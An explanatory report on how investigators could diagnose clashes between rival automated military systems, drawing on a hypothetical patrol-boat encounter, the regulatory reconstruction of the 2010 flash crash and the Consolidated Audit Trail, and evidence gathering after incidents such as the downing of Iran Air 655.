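# Diagnosing clashes between opposing military systems without shared records

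## What an investigator has to establish after two automated systems clash

Armed forces increasingly use machines that detect, track and sometimes fire on a target with little human help. When machines from rival states meet and shots follow, both governments need to know why. The task resembles an air-accident investigation, except that nobody can order the two sides to hand over their evidence. Each government holds part of it, keeps that part secret and may have reason to falsify it. Methods for dealing with these problems come from several fields, including financial regulation, accident investigation and arms control.

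Suppose two states, Red and Blue, send uncrewed patrol boats into a disputed strait. Blue's boat is programmed to point its fire-control radar, which aims the gun, at any armed vessel that comes within two kilometres, and to return fire when it detects gunfire. Red's boat is programmed to fire a warning burst across the bow of any vessel whose fire-control radar locks on to it. One night the Red boat swerves around a fishing trawler and strays to 1.9 kilometres from the Blue boat. Blue's radar locks on at 02:14:07. Red's boat fires its warning burst at 02:14:09, and a second later Blue's boat returns fire and sinks it. Neither government has ordered a shot. Blue's record shows an armed boat coming closer and then opening fire. Red's record shows a radar lock-on and a warning burst, then stops. Only Red's record includes the trawler, and neither includes the other side's rules.

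### Four questions

To diagnose this encounter, an investigator has to answer four questions. In what order did things happen? What triggered each action? Which rule produced it, or which person chose it? Would it have happened if the other side had acted differently?

To establish the order of events, an investigator has to compare times from the two boats' separate clocks. Suppose Blue's clock is three seconds ahead of Red's, a difference engineers call a clock offset. Red's log records the radar lock-on at 02:14:07 and Red's burst at 02:14:09. Blue's log records the same lock-on at 02:14:10, one second after the time Red logged for the burst. A hasty investigator on Blue's side could conclude in good faith that Red had forged the lock-on to excuse an unprovoked shot.

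A trigger is the input or order that caused a system to take a particular action. The event just before an action need not be its trigger. Red's burst followed the lock-on by two seconds, but a Red officer who had been watching the boat's camera for a minute may have pressed a button for reasons unrelated to the radar.

Whether a rule or a person chose the action depends partly on the kind of weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radar emissions and dives on their source. He contrasts it with the American Predator, which he notes is not very different physically but is remotely operated, so a human selects its targets and orders its attacks.

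Many systems sit between these two. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a test in which a Swedish drone chose its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn for it. In late September 2026 the Dutch company Intelic tested an air-defence system in which software identified a hostile drone and a person made the final decision to launch the interceptor. Intelic's founder said the whole process could also run without that person, the Ukrainian site LB.ua reported in *Нідерландська Intelic випробувала ШІ-систему перехоплення дронів і впроваджує її в Україні* (2026). A setting can therefore determine whether the same equipment is an autonomous weapon, and an opponent who sees only the launch cannot tell which setting was used.

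The owner of a system may also be unable to tell whether AI was involved. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, a commentary critical of military AI, Hehir (2026) writes that when people pressed the US government about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Department of War replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part.

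No log contains the answer to whether Red would have fired if Blue had behaved differently, because those events did not occur. The investigator has to know both sides' rules and work out what they would have produced from another starting point, for instance with Blue's fire-control radar switched off. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) recounts a case where this is easy, involving two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's program set the price of a textbook on fly genetics at 1.27059 times the rival copy's price. The other seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first. Each round of repricing multiplied both prices by 1.27059 × 0.9983, or about 1.268. From a starting price of, say, $100, it would take about 52 rounds to reach the $23.6 million that the book reached in April 2011. Because both rules are known, the counterfactual can be calculated. If the first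 seller had used a multiplier of 1.0017 or less, the price would never have climbed.

Opposing militaries are unlikely to share their algorithms with one another, as Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, observed in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security. A system that learned its behaviour through machine learning may also have no written rule to share. Leys gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and beat an earlier version by 100 games to none, using strategies that experts described as previously unknown. The owner of a weapon trained this way could replay an encounter in a simulator to see what the weapon does, but could not simply look up why.

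An investigator would like to have an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who did what that is complete enough for an outsider to rebuild the sequence. After the clash in the strait, there are only two one-sided logs. Each is kept by one party and shows the other only as the log-keeper's sensors detected it. Blue's log can show when Blue's microphones picked up gunfire, but not what made Red's gun fire.

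### Four explanations that look alike

From Blue's side, an armed boat approached and fired. At least four different stories fit that observation, and each calls for a different response.

| Explanation | What lay behind Red's burst | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | A Red commander wanted a fight and ordered the boat to fire | Protest, deterrence or reprisal, directed at the government |
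| Human error | A Red operator mistook the trawler for a second Blue boat and pressed the button | Training, discipline, clearer orders, an apology |
| Fault in one system | Red's receiver reported a lock-on that never took place | Red withdraws the boat and repairs it |
| Interaction failure | Both boats' rules worked as written | At least one side changes a rule, or the two sides keep their boats apart |

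An interaction failure is a harmful outcome produced by two systems reacting to each other, though each may have worked as designed. The booksellers' price spiral was one. Ordinary testing is poor at finding such failures. Red's engineers could run their boat on their own range for a year and see nothing wrong, because half of the cause is a two-kilometre rule in Blue's software. If they blame the receiver and replace it, the new one will also detect the next lock-on correctly, and the gun will fire again. Mistaking a faulty receiver for an interaction failure is equally serious, because negotiating new patrol distances won't stop the receiver from reporting signals that don't exist.

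A military would find it hard to stop an interaction failure alone. Either bookseller could have stopped the spiral at little risk by setting a price ceiling, but a military that switches off its automatic response gives up some protection. Defense One gives a hypothetical example of two countries whose cyber defences automatically strike back at intruders. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information, B's defences attack A's infrastructure, A's defences respond, and each attack triggers another. Operators who noticed early could end the exchange by standing down, but whichever country did so first would be vulnerable to the other.

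The explanations can also combine. Leys discusses spoofing, in which an adversary or a third party feeds a weapon false or misleading information so that it fires first. His example is an armed group that puts a targeting radar on the roof of a school to draw in a Harpy drone. A complete and accurate log of that flight would show a real emission, a correct match and a successful attack. The drone did not malfunction, so an investigator who looks only for faults in the weapon will miss the deliberate act, which was placing the radar.

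Governments tend to respond before anyone has established what happened. An essay in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, argues that in periods of high tension people are more likely to mistake an error for a deliberate act. It cites the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Washington called it an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to fight America. Retaliation can also come quickly. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump immediately ordered a strike, then called it off less than an hour before it was due. To inform his decision, an inquiry into why the drone was shot down would have had to finish before the strike was due.

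BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that a group of American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that one country's automatic response to suspicious activity could look like an intentional attack to the other, which might retaliate before officials had established the facts. A misidentification can also risk escalation before anyone fires. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" comes from a single CNN source, so the size of the danger is uncertain.

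There is some evidence that machines make retaliation less likely. According to The Forge's summary of his work, Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames and surveys to study how militaries respond to losses, and found that they respond more mildly to the destruction of a drone than to that of a crewed aircraft. The essay contrasts this finding with events in February 2018, when an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the base that had launched it, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli jet, and Israel struck Syrian air defences in turn, until Russia intervened. This one episode does not refute the wargames, but it shows that losses may not stay confined to drones, and Lin-Greenberg's finding about milder responses is no help once people have died.

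### Where the "flash war" comparison comes from

Much of the writing on such clashes starts from the stock market. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell by almost a tenth within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Defense One drew the parallel in April 2015, warning that autonomous weapons caught in a feedback loop could start a "flash war". Scharre developed it in his 2016 report and again in *A Million Mistakes a Second*, a 2018 article for *Foreign Policy*. The article emphasizes speed and the lack of any battlefield equivalent to the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to suspend trading when a price moves too quickly. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* attributes this lack to the absence of a central authority in combat, since the exchange, not the traders, triggers a circuit breaker.

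The lack of an authority over both sides also makes diagnosis harder, a problem the literature on flash wars has given less attention. After a crash, a market regulator can compel every participant to produce its records, but no comparable body can compel Red and Blue. A war between machines might therefore resemble the crash in speed but be much harder to explain afterwards, even for people with unlimited time.

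### The search for a real case

Leys wrote in 2020 that no runaway interaction between adversarial autonomous weapons was known to have occurred. A short search of recent news, up to early October 2026, found no public reconstruction of a clash between two opposing autonomous weapons. Such a search would miss a secret incident, and a military with only its own logs might not be able to tell that the other side's weapon was autonomous.

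The closest candidate for such a clash is a fight between two uncrewed boats in the Black Sea. On 12 September 2026, Ukraine's Navy announced that its Sargan-3000 drone boat had sunk a Russian one, and released a video. TechRadar's *First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine* (2026) calls the boats autonomous in its headline but describes the gun as remote-controlled. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle* (2026) describes a human operator firing short bursts at the hull, mast and antennas of the Russian boat, which seems to have carried no defensive armament. Because a person operated the gun and the target apparently could not shoot back, there was no exchange between two automatic rules to diagnose.

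The episode is still a fair example of what outsiders can learn about a clash. The Kyiv Independent could not verify the Navy's account (*'First-ever battle'*, 2026). TechRadar noted that Ukraine had not confirmed the date, time or place of the fight, and that Russia had not confirmed that it took place. In *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*, Sutton (2026) identified the Russian boat from the Ukrainian images as an improved Zafir type, built for explosive attacks, but could only estimate the location. He also reports that during attacks such boats work closely with drones overhead, which can provide oversight and control. An investigator would need Russian records to establish whether anyone was steering this boat when it sank.

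Mediafax's *Război ca în filmele SF* describes a social media clip in which a Ukrainian ground robot catches an attacking Russian drone in a net. It calls both machines autonomous, with no evidence beyond the clip, and notes that the recording would have been lost if the drone had reached its target and exploded. Public footage of such encounters therefore comes disproportionately from machines that survived.

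The other report concerns a single trial of quadcopters that flew to the front line and then switched to a mode for attacking any target in a set area. The head of the company that made them said they had killed Russian soldiers, according to УНІАН's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The company inferred this from "a couple" of bodies that human-piloted drones found afterwards, so even the side that launched the weapons had to reconstruct what they did.

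No clash between two autonomous weapons has been documented, so most of the military cases in the following sections involve one automated or semi-automated weapon and a crewed aircraft.

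## How regulators reconstructed the 2010 flash crash from trading records

Investigators of the flash crash had a third party's record of every trade in the market where the fall began, including the account on each side. Nobody would have such a record after the clash in the strait. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, fell 5.1% in about thirteen minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next twenty-three. Those figures come from *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a study that began inside one of the regulators and went through several versions between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell and recovered with the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.

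The crash affected markets regulated by two federal agencies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now, and the E-mini is one of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares. Their staffs investigated together and published preliminary findings on 18 May and a 104-page final report on 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

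### Collecting the records

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains why the work would take so long. Rebuilding even a few hours of trading involved thousands of products, millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points. The procedures for creating, formatting and collecting the data were "neither standardized nor fully automated", and staff had to check the data once they had it. On 24 May an SEC official told the agencies' advisory committee that the findings were still preliminary because staff had so much data left to compile, according to minutes from the CFTC and SEC (2010).

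Futures trades were the easier half to reconstruct because every E-mini trade takes place on Globex, the electronic trading system of the exchange company CME Group, and CME reports each one to the CFTC. In the final version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues list the fields they used.

| Field | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Account identifiers | Which account bought and which sold |
| Price and quantity | How many contracts changed hands, and for how much |
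| Date and time | When the trade took place, to the nearest second |
| Sequence number | The order of trades within the same second |
| Order type | Whether the trade came from a market order or a limit order |
| Order number | Which trades belong to the same original order |
| Aggressiveness flag | Which side's order was already waiting, and which side's order arrived and matched it |

A market order executes immediately at the best available price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, so it may have to wait in the order book. A trade matches an incoming order with a waiting one, and the aggressiveness flag shows which account placed the incoming order. The flag doesn't record why the account placed it, so an investigator needs other evidence to identify a trigger.

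Timestamps to the nearest second were too coarse to put trades in order in this market, where the fastest traders made about six trades a second even on ordinary days. The order could be read from the sequence numbers instead. One machine had numbered every trade, so nobody had to estimate the offset between two clocks.

People can still introduce errors when they copy times from one document to another. The final version of the study quotes the official report as saying that the crucial sale began at "2:32 [CT] p.m.", but the inserted "CT", for Central Time, makes the sale an hour too late. It began at 2:32 Eastern Time, which is 1:32 Central, and the study's own analysis correctly starts the fall at 13:32 Central.

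Share trading was harder to reconstruct. Several exchanges, private trading systems and brokers traded the same stocks at the same time, so no single machine numbered all the trades. A record from one venue could miss most of them. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nasdaq's exchanges, whose data many researchers use to study fast traders, handled only about a third of the trading in Nasdaq-listed stocks in autumn 2010.

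The venues also had different rules, and staff had to find out whether these differences had deepened the fall. When a share price moved too sharply, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in that share to let more buyers arrive. Critics suggested that this had diverted sell orders to other venues and driven prices down further there. Others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges had stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, which the rules allowed when an exchange repeatedly failed to respond within a second.

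Each venue may have followed its own rules correctly while the combination worsened the crash, which would be an interaction failure. To test that idea, investigators had to align records from separate exchanges, each with its own clock. The SEC's final report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, has separate sections on both practices and on the order books of selected securities.

### The sell program and its 9% rule

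CFTC staff found their main lead by sorting accounts. About 250 firms had handled E-mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m., and staff began with the ten largest net buyers and the ten largest net sellers. The vast majority had both bought and sold. One had only sold, from about 2:32 until about 2:51, and its sales averaged 9% of the contracts traded in that time. The preliminary report cites the CFTC chairman's testimony to Congress on 11 May, so staff had probably picked out this account within five days of the crash. The law generally barred the agencies from disclosing more about it. Mother Jones (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial, a company in Kansas.

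According to the final report, the seller wanted to protect shares it held against a fall in prices. It used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

Selling under a rule of this kind can trigger more selling. Suppose high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, pass the same 1,000 contracts among themselves ten times in a minute. The sell program counts 10,000 contracts of volume and sells 900 more in the next minute, although no new buyer has appeared. Something like this seems to have happened on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues, in the December 2010 version of their study, describe high-frequency traders buying from the large sellers and then rapidly trading the contracts with one another, which they call a "hot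 potato" effect. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trade-press account of the official findings, adds that the extra volume made the sell program trade more aggressively.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The next trade would have moved the price by more than six index points, so an automatic safeguard on Globex paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still submit and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then climbed, and the program kept selling as they rose.

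The same seller had sold 75,000 contracts in a single day once before, within the previous twelve months. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that took price, time and volume into account, and the sale took more than five hours. The comparison suggests that the 9% rule mattered more than the size of the order, although the market may also have been calmer then.

### Sorting 15,000 accounts by behaviour

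An account number does not show whether its owner is a pension fund or a fast trading firm, and E-mini traders have no official designations. Kirilenko and his colleagues Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun therefore had to infer each account's role from its trades. They examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May and used the first three days as a baseline for normal behaviour.

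The table below gives the rules from the final version of the study. The numbers of accounts come from the December 2010 version, which used slightly different thresholds and called the market makers "intermediaries".

| Category | Rule | Accounts on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active accounts that passed the tests for an intermediary | 16 |
| Market makers | All other accounts that passed those tests | 179 |
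| Fundamental buyers | Traded at least 10 contracts that day and ended with net purchases of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,263 |
| Fundamental sellers | The same, with net sales | 1,276 |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts that day | 6,880 |
| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else | 5,808 |

An intermediary buys from people who want to sell now and sells to people who want to buy a little later, so it trades a lot but holds little. The study used three tests to identify such accounts. The account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three baseline days. Its net position at the end of the day had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume. Its minute-by-minute position typically had to be within 0.5% of daily volume of its closing position. An account that traded 10,000 contracts every day would therefore have to end each day within about 500 contracts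 of where it started, and usually stay within about 50 contracts of its closing position.

The authors applied these tests only to the three days before the crash. If they had included 6 May, a fast trader that abandoned its usual strategy in the panic might have been dropped from the group, making the group's behaviour look steadier than it was. They sorted accounts into the other four categories afresh each day, because some of those accounts traded on only one day. An account was therefore labelled a "fundamental seller" on 6 May partly because of what it did during the crash.

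They then estimated how the holdings of high-frequency traders and of market makers moved with the price from second to second. For each group, the baseline equation was

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ β(i)·Δp(t−i) + ε(t), with i running from 0 to 20.

Here y(t) is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δy(t) is its change since the previous second, Δp is the change in price, and ε(t) is what the equation leaves unexplained. The β coefficients describe how the group's trading relates to price changes in the same second and in each of the previous twenty seconds. In the baseline, high-frequency traders tended to buy in seconds when the price rose, while market makers tended to buy when it fell, which is the textbook behavior for market makers.

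To test whether either pattern changed on 6 May, the model included a second set of coefficients that applied only while prices were falling and a third that applied only during the recovery. For high-frequency traders during the fall, only the added coefficient for the price change four seconds earlier was statistically significant. With about two dozen coefficients tested at the usual 5% level, about one would be expected to appear significant by chance. Seven coefficients changed during the recovery, but a joint test found little evidence that the overall pattern had shifted. Market makers' behaviour changed in both periods.

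The fastest programs appear to have behaved during the fall much as they had on the three ordinary days before it, so the crash did not require them to malfunction. On those three days, they accounted for about 34% of the aggressive buying at the best offered price, but about 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before that price rose. The pattern was similar for selling before the price fell. Taking the last few orders at a price speeds up the next price change, which matters little on a quiet day but may matter a great deal when thousands of contracts are for sale.

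High-frequency traders also held too few contracts to stop the fall. As a group, they never held more than about 4,000, compared with a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped significantly further as they did so.

### What the records left in dispute

Kirilenko and colleagues revised their conclusions about high-frequency traders over the years while studying the same trades. In December 2010 they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash, but that their responses had "exacerbated market volatility". In May 2014 they wrote, more carefully, that the traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the final version, they reported that the traders' pattern did not change, and they declined to draw causal conclusions from the regressions because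 prices and holdings influence each other.

Bloomberg reported in 2015 that, within four days of the crash, CME had found no support for the idea that trading algorithms in its futures had caused the fall, and had suggested that the stock exchanges' differing practices were the problem. CME had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The CFTC and SEC, which had both the same futures trades and the stock data, concluded that the triggering event took place in CME's market.

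Later researchers disagreed about the part the sell program played. Kirilenko and colleagues summarize several of their accounts. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the large seller never sent orders that would execute immediately. If so, the program waited for buyers and did not push the price down directly. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades and reported that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute at once. They suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, so that traders stopped passing the selling pressure on to the stock market. David Easley and two co-authors measured how one-sided the flow of orders had become and found it abnormal in the hours before the crash. In those conditions, a different sale might also have set off a crash.

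The order-type field shows whether the program used market orders, but few people can see the field and match it to the right account. The 2014 version of the study reports that the CFTC shut off academic access to the relevant data after the authors published their first results, and that this prevented them from estimating how much the fast traders' behaviour cost the market makers.

The trading records cannot show whether the market would have crashed without the program, or with a program that slowed down when prices fell. Unlike the two booksellers' spiral, the crash cannot be recalculated from another starting point. Investigators knew the seller's rule in detail, but to rerun the afternoon they would also have needed the rules of the traders who responded to it, and the records show only what those traders did that day. The earlier five-hour sale is probably the best available substitute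 for a rerun, but it is a single case.

### The orders that never traded

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, an independent trader, on American charges of manipulating the E-mini. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they execute. CME shows all traders how many contracts are waiting to be bought or sold at prices near the last trade, but not who placed the orders. A large false offer to sell can therefore lead other traders' programs to predict a fall in price, much as a decoy radar can mislead a drone.

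According to an FBI affidavit that Bloomberg described, Sarao's programs offered about $200 million of contracts for sale on the day of the crash, between 20% and 29% of all sell orders at the time. The programs replaced or modified the orders 19,000 times before cancelling them, and none of them executed. The CFTC said that the resulting imbalance had "contributed to market conditions" in which the price fell. Its chairman, Timothy Massad, added that many factors had combined to cause the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much of the fall on 6 May was due to him.

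Five years earlier, the investigators' preliminary report had listed six working hypotheses, none of them about manipulation. Staff also reported finding no evidence of mistyped orders, hacking or terrorism. When the final report came out, one analyst told WatersTechnology that "there was no market manipulation".

Andrei Kirilenko, who worked on both the official investigation and the academic study, told Bloomberg that the agencies had based their analysis of these futures mainly on completed trades. Sarao's cancelled orders had produced no trades, so they did not appear in that analysis. The agencies did see the orders' effect on the total, noting in their preliminary report that the CME order book held many more sell orders than buy orders between 2:30 and 2:45. They apparently did not break that total down by account, which would have shown that one trader was behind a large part of it.

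The data for such a breakdown existed. Terrence Duffy, CME's executive chairman, told a Senate committee in 2014 that the exchange kept "every message, every order and every trade". CME staff had noticed Sarao placing and cancelling large orders in 2009 and had warned him. They also contacted him about his trading on the day of the crash. By 2014 another researcher, Adam Clark-Joseph, had used message-level data, but to check how quickly the high-frequency traders acted. The case against Sarao began with a whistle-blower who had studied the crash independently, according to the whistle-blower's lawyer.

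Unexamined records can still solve a case years later if someone keeps them, but an investigator who thinks they are missing will stop looking. The trading data did lack direct evidence of intent, which is part of the definition of spoofing. A message log can show 19,000 changes and no executions, but it cannot show what the trader meant to do. Prosecutors had to infer Sarao's intent from that pattern and from what he said about it, including a March 2010 email telling CME that he had been showing a friend how high-frequency traders behave.

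### The Consolidated Audit Trail

For shares, the remedy was to collect the scattered records in one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). American exchanges and brokers report each order to the CAT and what became of it, so investigators can see cancelled orders as well as those that traded. Under an SEC regulation called Rule 613, the exchanges run the database jointly with FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The CAT links reports from different firms to trace each order from the customer through the brokers to an exchange, and it ties orders to a customer through an identifier that works across markets. It covers shares and options but not futures such as the E-mini, so investigators of another crash like that of 2010 would still have to combine it with a separate futures record.

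The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 also set limits on clock error. Brokers have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the official time maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and exchanges within 100 microseconds. Timestamps for orders handled by hand need only be accurate to a second. Two brokers' clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so timestamps alone cannot show which broker acted first if their actions were closer together than that. The same limit would be enough to show the order of events for the boats in the strait, where the lock-on and the burst were two seconds apart.

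In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. By 2025 the figure had passed $248 million, mainly because trading and message traffic had grown, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 order on funding the system, leaving open who should pay.

The trail also worried people whose trades it records. In 2019 SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, supported the CAT's purpose but objected that up to 3,000 users at 24 organizations would be able to download customers' personal data and transactions in bulk. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who objects on principle that people have a right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". The SEC has since ended the reporting of personally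 identifiable information, but the CAT keeps anonymized customer identifiers. An investigator can therefore still follow one customer across markets but must get the name elsewhere.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a package of cuts. The operators may now delete data more than three years old, and exchanges no longer have to report messages they rejected. The SEC (2026) estimated that the package would save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet* explains that the largest saving comes from storage. Some of the cuts could hinder investigators. Sarao was arrested almost five years after the crash, and evidence of a similar scheme in shares could now be deleted before anybody thought to look for it.

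In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on whether the CAT was needed. The exchanges replied that there was "no realistic fallback" if it were eliminated, according to *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026). On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to keep the CAT but take it over. The agency would repeal Rule 613, replace it with a rule requiring exchanges and brokers to report substantially the same information to the SEC or its contractor, and fund the CAT through congressional appropriations. The existing clock requirements would carry over. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the present reporting duties continue until the SEC adopts the new rule.

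### Four conditions for a reconstruction

Compulsory reporting came first because it put the evidence beyond the parties' control before anyone knew there would be a crash. The exchange had already recorded the fund company's sell program and Sarao's orders, so the company did not have to decide whether to reveal the program, and Sarao could not alter the record of his orders afterwards. After the clash in the strait, the only records are those kept by the two sides under suspicion.

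The finding that high-frequency traders behaved normally on 6 May depends on persistent account identities, which made it possible to compare the same accounts' trading that day and on the three days before. It also depends on the exchange knowing who its customers are. A CFTC (2010) review of CME's record-keeping devoted sections to how the exchange identified the sources of orders and the owners of accounts. A navy that could not tell one Red patrol boat from another would have no baseline for judging whether the boat that fired had behaved unusually.

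Common clocks let regulators put the events in order. A single machine ordered every E-mini trade, while in the share market the CAT relies on firms to keep their separate clocks close to one official time. Red and Blue could each set their boats' clocks by satellite and stay well within the CAT's limits, so common clocks may be the easiest of the four for rivals to match.

The last condition was an authority over all the parties. The CFTC and SEC could require exchanges and brokers to report, and prosecutors could charge a trader who lied. But Sarao lived in Britain, so the United States had to request his extradition. Red and Blue had no such authority over them, so they could adopt the other three conditions only by agreement, and either could stop complying on the night of the clash.

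## Collecting evidence after a military incident

Nobody stores the evidence of a naval clash for both sides, so investigators have to find out what exists and collect it before it is lost. After the clash in the strait, part of Red's computer is on the seabed, Blue's log is on a drive at a naval base, and the trawler's crew may have filmed the shots on a phone. The table lists the main kinds of evidence and the obstacles to using them.

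| Source | Who holds it | What it can show | How soon it may be lost | Why the holder may keep it secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat-system log | The force that fired | What the sensors measured, what operators pressed, when the weapon launched | When the vehicle sinks or burns, or when new data overwrites it | It reveals how far and how well the sensors see |
| Datalink traffic | Units on the network, and sometimes an eavesdropper | What one unit told another about a target | Immediately, unless somebody records it | It reveals message formats and which units were present |
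| Operator displays and voice | The unit that fired, and its crew's memories | What people saw and said before firing | Unrecorded speech is gone at once, and memories shift within days | It exposes the crew to blame and reveals their rules for firing |
| Flight recorders | Whoever controls the crash site | Height, speed, heading and cockpit sound up to the hit | Underwater beacons stop after one to three months | The contents may contradict a public account |
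| Drone memory | The owner, or whoever recovers the drone | Flight path, images, sometimes commands received | On impact, or when the drone destroys itself | The owner protects its software, and the captor hides what it has managed to read |
| Wreckage | Whoever controls the ground or salvages the seabed | The type of weapon and the direction of the hit | Within days, if people move it or the sea scatters it | It can identify the country that supplied the weapon |
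| Signals intelligence | Intelligence agencies, including those of third countries | Orders, conversations and radar emissions | It never exists unless somebody was listening | It tells an adversary which channels to stop using |
| Civilian sensors | Satellite companies, flight-tracking sites, air traffic control | Where an aircraft was, or what a building looked like on a given day | Archives may last for years, but nobody can fill a gap later | Companies sell the data, and officials may fear liability |

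Investigators have to collect the shortest-lived evidence first and can leave archived satellite images until later. A navy can seal a drive and take separate statements from its operators within hours. Once the operators have discussed the incident, an investigator can no longer tell whether four people each noticed the same thing or one noticed it and the other three agreed.

Civilian records are often the easiest way to check a military's account of its own actions. On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers at the Borris training ground fired at what they took to be a drone. The flight-tracking site Flightradar showed a passenger aircraft passing at 2,800 metres. The army replied that its soldiers had fired about ten minutes later, at an object only 150 to 200 metres up. Danish journalists then found witnesses who remembered earlier shots, and the defence minister ordered a new report. In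 it, the army conceded that the soldiers had fired earlier than it had stated and that the airliner might have been passing at the time, according to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, relaying AFP. The tracking data gave the airliner's position and time but could not show what the soldiers were aiming at.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both Iranian airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's recordings with what its crew remembered.

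The *Vincennes*' Aegis system, which connected the ship's radar, displays and missiles, had recorded the encounter on tape. The Navy sent the tapes by hand to its laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, under chain of custody, documenting everyone who handled them. Specialists extracted the airliner's position, movement and transponder replies second by second, along with the messages the ship had exchanged over a datalink. They also reconstructed which buttons the main console operators had pressed and what figures had been available on their screens. Investigators could therefore examine both what the aircraft did and what the crew could have known about it.

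Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given the first public account. He said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's situation report to its headquarters also conflicted with the ship's own tapes. The table compares what the crew believed with what Aegis had recorded. The crew's impression of the speed comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, and everything else, including the actual speed, comes from the US Department of Defense.

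| | What the crew reported or concluded | What the recordings and other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Falling by 1,000 feet per mile | Climbing continuously, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Speed | That of a fighter | About 380 knots (440 miles per hour) shortly before the hit |
| Route | Veering off course to attack | Inside a corridor 20 miles wide, 3 or 4 miles from its centre line |
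| Transponder | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | The code that the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned to the flight |

The false transponder reading has a plausible technical explanation. A transponder replies to a radar signal with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner was transmitting Mode III code 6760, and the ship's main radar system never recorded any other code for it. But one operator, using a separate control unit, saw a Mode II reply with code 1100 and reported an F-14.

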